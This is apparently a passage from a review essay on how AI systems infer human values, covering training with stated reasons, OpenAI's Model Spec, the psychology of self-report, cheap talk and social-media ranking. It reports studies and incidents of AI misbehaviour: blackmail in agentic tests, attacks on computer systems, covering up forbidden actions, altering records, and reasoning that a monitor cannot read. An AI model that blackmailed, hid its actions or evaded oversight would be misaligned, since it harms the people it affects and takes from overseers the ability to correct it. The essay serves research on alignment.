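The second and third rows compare example with explanation most directly. Both showed the right behaviour in the same kind of situation, but adding reasons removed most of the misbehaviour that remained with examples alone. The results were similar when the researchers cut several of the datasets to 8,000 examples each, which suggests that the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

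A likely explanation is the same ambiguity as in the example of the robot and the large red box. Ten thousand refusals fit both the rule "don't coerce people" and the rule "don't do this in stories like these". A stated reason makes the first rule more likely. The researchers explain it slightly differently. They think Claude's earlier safety training consisted mostly of chat and didn't cover situations in which it acts by itself, so the model fell back on what it had read about AI systems, including a good deal of science fiction. In one of the tests, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour depended partly on the name, which should make no difference.

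One result complicates the conclusion that reasons are what matters. The advice conversations went through several rounds of editing, and in the last one Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this last round, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra training. The replies from the earlier rounds were also advice about dilemmas and presumably gave reasons too, so it must matter a great deal which reasons the replies give.

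The other complication is that the explanations were also examples. The model learned by imitating an assistant that explains itself, which differs from being told a principle and working out what follows from it.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues came closer to just telling a model about values by training it on documents about the constitution. Language models wrote these documents to resemble ordinary reading material. The researchers also rewrote the documents as conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant gives the same information. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the conversations, but they did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

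Among the models the researchers trained, those that remembered the constitution better also tended to answer open-ended questions about values better and to blackmail less often, so they had evidently learned more than how to recite it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

The researchers added fictional stories about AI characters that behave well, with narration that gives the characters' reasons. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none targeted the situations in the tests. With a large set of documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, where the starting rate of 22% is an average over three tests. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement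 learning.

The stories contain examples of good behaviour as well as reasons for it, so this result doesn't show that explanation alone was responsible either. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the combination works best. They also found that variety helps by itself. When they gave the assistant tools it didn't need in some practice conversations and made the background instructions more varied, the models improved faster on the tests, even without any added explanation.

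### Whether the training carries over

A low misbehaviour score on a test is less reassuring when the training resembled the test, so Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated audit, which looks for many kinds of bad behaviour in other situations. Direct training on cases like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall result there, though its training used far less text, none of which resembled the tests.

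Anthropic's released models show the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations like the tests, hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained on the newer material instead. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it. However, the released models differ in many other ways, so the experiments with a single model are better evidence about the effects of the training.

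Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less encouraging assessment from the same company. Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside neural networks, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

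The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious training generalised poorly, and they claim only that some kinds of training do better. They tested mostly small and medium-sized models on a limited number of scenarios, and say they can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog acknowledges the progress on blackmail but reports other failures in simulated workplaces, such as agents that altered records or hid a change to a program. There is therefore fairly good evidence that teaching reasons generalises better than giving bare examples, but only weak evidence that it generalises far enough. Lindsey's assessment summarises experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it covers newer models and a wider range of attempts.

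Kutasov and colleagues trained their models on explanations written for the user, with the models' separate private reasoning switched off. Misbehaviour fell, which shows that the training changed what the models did, at least in the tests, but not that they act for the reasons they give. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's explanations may become a less useful check.

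### What instructions leave to judgement

OpenAI also has a public document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. Like Claude's constitution, it is a company's text, but part of it covers how a model should work out what a particular person wants, so it is informal guidance for a listener. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision in October 2026 that treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Under this revision, models also need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

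*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI describes two opposite mistakes it wants to avoid. One is following instructions only literally, which makes a model least useful in the cases its users didn't foresee. The other is made by a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so puts its own judgement in place of theirs. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model may point this out and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its guess about their eventual decision as a decision they have already made.

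Milli and colleagues' robots faced much the same choice. Overriding orders helped when the robot's model of its owner was correct and could backfire when it wasn't. OpenAI's rule gives up some of the possible gain to avoid the loss. Under such a rule, the coffee robot could tell its owner that the route passes the laptop, and would then take the route if the owner still wanted it. The robot would use its inferences about the owner to choose what to mention, but would leave the choice of route to the owner.

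OpenAI gave a broader reason for this restraint in an earlier account of the Spec. It explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal independently. If models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone who used them. This argument is about who should have authority, so it would apply even to a model that inferred people's values perfectly.

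A model may use evidence other than instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec explains how a model should use earlier conversations, stored memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to what it knows about the user without generalising too far from it, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. For example, if a customer has chosen JetBlue three times and now asks for the cheapest flight, the booking assistant might use the old bookings to choose between two equally cheap flights, but it shouldn't use them to change the request.

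OpenAI wants models to ask when an instruction is unclear and to raise consequences the user may have overlooked, but every question and warning takes up some of the user's time. Li and colleagues' formula includes the same trade-off, between the burden on the person and the disagreement with what they want. A designer who writes down the formula has to choose α and β, whereas a model that follows the Spec has to judge the balance in each conversation. Mowshowitz approves of much of this guidance, but complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several principles support the same answer. Such examples can't teach a model which principle should prevail when principles conflict.

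## Whether people's words report what they value

A model that treats instructions as the clearest signal of what people value relies on people knowing what they value and saying so truthfully. So do learners that use descriptions, rationales or interview answers. Most experiments so far could not test this, because the researchers told participants which preferences to convey. Psychologists and economists have tested it by comparing what people say about their reasons, spending and plans with what they do.

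### Reasons for a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain a choice, they mostly report a theory of what would make anybody choose that way.

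This is a problem for a learner that uses rationales, though people can be wrong about what caused a choice and still be right about what they want. A shopper who picks the rightmost of four identical pairs "because of the knit" can't have chosen it for that reason, since all four have the same knit. But a learner that believed the shopper would infer a liking for good knitwear, which may well be true. A learner that saw only the choices would infer a liking for things on the right, which the shopper doesn't have.

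In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found an error they called choice blindness. Participants chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and otherwise often gave reasons for a choice they had not made. According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations were as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as explanations of real choices. A robot therefore can't use a confident tone to judge which reasons are true.

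Johansson told the society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap and were too polite to mention it. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research. But a swap guarantees that the stated reason is wrong, so the experiment can't show how often people's reasons are wrong when nobody has tricked them. Participants were also choosing which of two strangers was more attractive, a question few people care much about.

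Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes people supposedly can't report. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, add that the early experiments assumed everyone weighs all the features of an option, when many people use shortcuts. Their own experiments come close to asking people for their reward function. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes, or between two films, that differed on nine features, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. They then stated how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices, much as inverse reinforcement learning would, and compared the fitted weights with the stated ones. They also paid observers to study someone else's choices and estimate that person's weights.

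| Choices | Correlation with people's own reports | Correlation with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, same set for everyone | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Homes, different set for each person | 0.86 | – |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 |

The observers were in much the same position as a robot that learns only from behaviour, and people's own reports were clearly more accurate. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was only 0.44. The common belief that few people know their own weights therefore seems too pessimistic, at least for choices like these.

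About half of the people choosing homes used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. A bigger limitation is that participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the researchers gave them the list of features. In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, the real influence was something nobody would have put on such a list. Accuracy also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no questionnaire about self-insight predicted who would be accurate, so a robot couldn't use one to decide whom to believe.

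The fitted weights also came from the participants' choices. The experiment shows that people can describe how they chose, but if temptation or haste had distorted those choices, an accurate description of them would have reflected the same distortion.

### Prices and plans

Economists can compare what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. Someone asked what they would pay for a mug loses nothing by answering inaccurately, so researchers need a method that rewards honesty. In one such method, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, the person names a price and the researchers then draw another at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the named one, the person must buy the mug at the drawn price. The person's best strategy is to name what the mug is really worth to them. If it is worth $10, naming $12 changes the outcome only when the draw falls between $10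 and $12, and they would then pay too much. Naming $8 changes it only when the draw falls between $8 and $10, and they would then miss the chance to buy the mug for less than it is worth to them.

Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average when the question was hypothetical. Economists call this hypothetical bias. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, analysed 28 earlier studies, in a field concerned mainly with public goods. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payment was 1.35, well below the factor of two or three that many economists expected, though a few ratios were far higher.

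Schmidt and Bijmolt found a larger bias in stated prices for expensive products and for specialty goods, so a learner that relies on those prices will get the ratios between the owner's weights wrong. If every price were 21% too high, the ratios would still be right, and the learner could correct the prices by dividing by 1.21. Part of the bias may come from truthful answers, since an owner can believe that something is worth $500 without having $500 to spend.

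Schmidt and Bijmolt also compared asking for a price directly with an indirect method, in which people choose between imaginary products and researchers calculate how much they value each feature. The indirect method is very similar to learning a reward from comparisons. Its bias was about ten percentage points higher than that of direct questions, although many marketing researchers had trusted it more because choosing between products resembles shopping and doesn't draw attention to the price. Turning a question into a choice evidently doesn't make the answer more truthful unless the choice has consequences. Comparisons between two videos of a robot arm are also hypothetical, since the person doesn't have to live with the path they pick.

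People's intentions also predict their behaviour imperfectly. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, report an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behaviour across 465 studies, so intentions account for about 18% of the variance in behaviour. The correlation fell to 0.22 when the researchers took past behaviour into account. McDermott (2016) cites an earlier, higher average of 0.53.

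Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions, because correlations can't show whether changing someone's intention changes what they do. On average, the intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and the behaviour by 0.36.

Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross-section*, argue that many such studies measure the wrong thing. Researchers often ask people whether they intend to exercise regularly over the next six months, then count the minutes they exercised last week. Jekauc and colleagues would instead ask each day from Monday to Friday whether a person intends to go to Friday's class, then check whether they went. They also point out that a correlation across a group doesn't show how one person's plans relate to that person's actions. In one study they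 describe, about half of the variation in intentions to exercise came from individuals' intentions changing over time.

A study can understate how accurate people's words are if their intentions change before their behaviour is measured. In *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, Conner and Norman (2022) report that across seven studies of physical activity, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people whose intentions had stayed the same and 0.27 for people whose intentions had changed. But other flaws make words look more accurate than they are. Many studies rely on people's own accounts of what they did, so they compare one self-report with another. Intentions, together with people's sense of control, explained 31% of the variation in self-reported behaviour but only 20% of the variation in objectively measured behaviour.

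These studies show how well what people say predicts what they do, not whether what they say is true. Someone who says they will run every morning but stays in bed may have lied, changed their mind or failed to do what they wanted. A robot that only has to predict when its owner will get up should trust the owner's past behavior over their stated plans. A robot that is supposed to help the owner live as they would like can't rely on past behavior alone, because the owner may still want to run.

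### Speakers who gain by exaggerating

The people in these studies mostly had no reason to mislead anyone. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Crawford and Sobel studied how much a speaker can convey when the listener wants something slightly different and the speaker's statements carry no direct penalty and can't be checked. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

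Suppose several people share a household robot, and each tells it how urgent their errand is. The true urgency, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The robot aims to give each errand attention equal to θ, but the person asking would like θ + b, where b is 0.1. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the attention given and its preferred amount. If the robot took every report as true, everybody would add 0.1 to the true urgency. If it then subtracted 0.1, they would add more, so exact numbers would soon become useless.

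Two rough messages can still work. People say "it can wait" if the urgency is below some cut-off x and "it's urgent" if it is above x. The robot responds with the average of each range, which is x/2 or (1 + x)/2. A person exactly at the cut-off must have no reason to prefer one message to the other, so the attention they want, x + b, must lie halfway between the two responses:

x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2]

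x = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the robot gives 0.15 if the person says "it can wait" and 0.65 if they say "urgent". A person with an urgency of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both amounts. People with more urgent errands prefer to say "urgent" and those with less urgent ones prefer "it can wait", so nobody has a reason to lie. But the robot gets only about 0.88 bits of information about the person's urgency. In general, N different messages can work only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

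| Extra attention the person wants (b) | Most messages that can work |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so talking conveys nothing |

This hurts the speakers too. With b = 0.1 and two messages, their average loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if they could guarantee complete honesty.

A robot that serves one owner and has no other aim gives that owner no reason to exaggerate. A user's interests diverge from a personal assistant's when the assistant also has to earn money for the company that runs it, or protect other people from the user. The user might then claim to be a doctor to get around a restriction. When several users share a system, their interests differ from each other's even if the system is fair. If it sets the heating to the average of two requests, somebody who wants 24 degrees can ask for 28 to cancel out a housemate's 20. A better rule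 can remove the reason to exaggerate, as the price lottery does. With three housemates, the system could do this by using the middle request.

Social media users also give feedback strategically. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, who reported that users often block or report posts to influence what other people see. Some platforms limit how much such signals count, and have explored scores for how much to trust each user. Adjusting the speaker model in this way reduces the damage but doesn't remove the conflict of interests.

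### Deeds that mislead

People's actions can be just as poor a guide to what they value. Cunningham and colleagues quote an example from a Meta document: 0.72% of users turned on a setting that hides the number of likes, but 35% kept it on when it was on by default. A learner that treated both figures as the result of choices would infer from the first that almost nobody wanted to hide likes and from the second that about a third of users did, when most users probably never considered the setting.

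Habit also weakens the link between what people want and what they do. Conner and Norman's 2022 review describes research in which some experience of an activity made intentions better predictors of behavior, but a great deal of experience made them worse, perhaps because the activity had become automatic. An owner who has carried coffee past the same desk for ten years may do it again when there is a laptop on the desk, even if they would rather keep coffee away from it.

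People can also lack the means to do what they want. Several studies found that intentions predict behaviour less well among poorer people, although the results for physical activity are mixed. Conner and Norman suggest that the same goal may be harder to reach with less money, time and opportunity. A learner that inferred values from behaviour alone would conclude that poorer people care less about their health, when they may have fewer ways to look after it. To avoid this mistake, the learner would need information about the options each person had.

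### What social media feeds learn from clicks and answers

Social media companies have the most experience of choosing between what people say and what they do. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking this way keeps people on the platform. Twitter users who had a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

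Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked whether ranking tweets by engagement also gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets from two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users, one ranked by engagement and the other by time, and asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users rated the tweets in the engagement-based feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Tweets in the engagement-based feed also expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents.

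Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each participant had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-based feed, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The third feed also had fewer tweets from political opponents. It matched users' stated preferences better, but it could leave them with a more one-sided view of politics.

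That result doesn't show that people misreported their preferences, since they may really enjoy attacks on their opponents. If so, the problem is giving each person what they want. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. The simulation also drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them selected for engagement, and nobody used the resulting feed.

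*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares feeds with broader values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. The researchers asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) which values mattered to them, and used a language model to label the values posts expressed. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with their stated values. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

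Some kinds of engagement matched people's values much better than others:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this explanation directly, and the engagement data came from only 149 people. If the explanation is right, the replies do express people's values, because somebody who argues with a post is acting on what they believe. The algorithm's mistake is to treat the argument as a request for more posts like it. A learner that read the words of the reply would be less likely to make that mistake.

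Platforms also use stated preferences. Five of the seven platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop used surveys about individual posts, with questions such as whether a post was worth the user's time. In a 15-day test at Facebook, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to this question reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models was associated with users staying longer, but others did not, and there is no clear public evidence of this link.

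Surveys have practical weaknesses too. Few people answer them, so platforms predict everybody else's answers, and one platform reported a typical correlation of only 0.2 between its predictions and real answers. The answers also depend a good deal on wording. Users rarely give less than four out of five, which is why YouTube tried a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Clicks are a worse measure of what people say they want, but platforms have far more of them.

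### Values that take shape in conversation

All of these comparisons assume that a person has fixed values, which can be inferred more or less accurately from their words or actions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues question this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that people construct preferences from values such as kindness or beauty, whose meaning a ranking of options can't capture. Some values may also have no common scale, in which case there is no true set of weights to find. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role, such as that of an assistant, and that are agreed on by the people it affects.

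An owner who has never wondered whether a robot should interrupt guests to deliver coffee may have no view until the robot asks. Answering then forms the preference as much as it reports one. Some experiments support this. Conner and Norman describe studies in which asking people how much they would regret not acting made their intentions better predictors of their behaviour, but only if the question came before they stated those intentions. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted because they had reached it through the wrong movement, and this mistake changed their later preferences.

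The evidence doesn't show that people make up all their preferences on the spot. Li and colleagues found no sign that interviews with GPT-4 changed people's judgements, and participants in a study by Morris and colleagues could describe weights that fitted 100 choices. People probably have fairly settled preferences about familiar things like homes, and less settled ones about situations they have never faced. A learner that asks leading questions about unfamiliar situations could create preferences and then model them accurately.

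### When words and deeds disagree

Suppose the coffee robot's owner says "I don't want coffee near the laptop", then guides the arm right past it. Before this, the robot thought it equally likely that the owner minds and doesn't mind. Let e_w be the probability that a statement gives the wrong answer and e_d the probability that a path does. If the two kinds of error are independent, Bayes' rule gives

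odds that the owner minds = (1 − e_w)/e_w × e_d/(1 − e_d)

With e_w = 10% and e_d = 30%, the odds are 9 × 3/7 = 3.9, a probability of 79%. If the robot swaps the two error rates, it calculates a probability of 21% from the same evidence.

| Words wrong | Paths wrong | Chance the owner minds | After three such paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 79% | 41% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 30% | 10% | 21% | 0.3% |

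The last column assumes that each path is a separate piece of evidence. If the owner took all three paths out of the same habit, the second and third add nothing, and the probability in the first row stays at 79%. Clicks are a risky source because a platform may record thousands from one person, and if a learner treats them as independent, the clicks will soon outweigh anything the person says.

The robot can't work out the error rates by counting how often words and paths disagree, because they would conflict 34% of the time in both the first row and the third. Goals and planning errors can't be separated from behaviour alone for a similar reason. A third source with independent errors, such as what the owner says after watching a recording of the path, would help if all three sources are right more often than not. The designer again has to assume that this is true of people.

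The robot can also ask about a particular action at a particular time, such as "Shall I go round the laptop tomorrow morning?" The owner will experience the result of the answer. This is better than asking "Why did you take it past the laptop?", because people can fluently explain even choices they never made. The reply is only partly new evidence, though, because a false belief about laptops would affect both it and the owner's earlier statement.

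The robot can sometimes stay uncertain and still act sensibly. Suppose a detour reduces the owner's reward by 1 unit, and passing the laptop reduces it by 4 units if the owner minds and by nothing otherwise. The detour is worthwhile if the chance that the owner minds is above 25%. After one contradictory path, the robot should go round if it uses the error rates in the first or second row, so it doesn't need to decide between them. With the rates in the third row, it should go straight past, but it's probably worth asking the owner first if the question takes only a few seconds.
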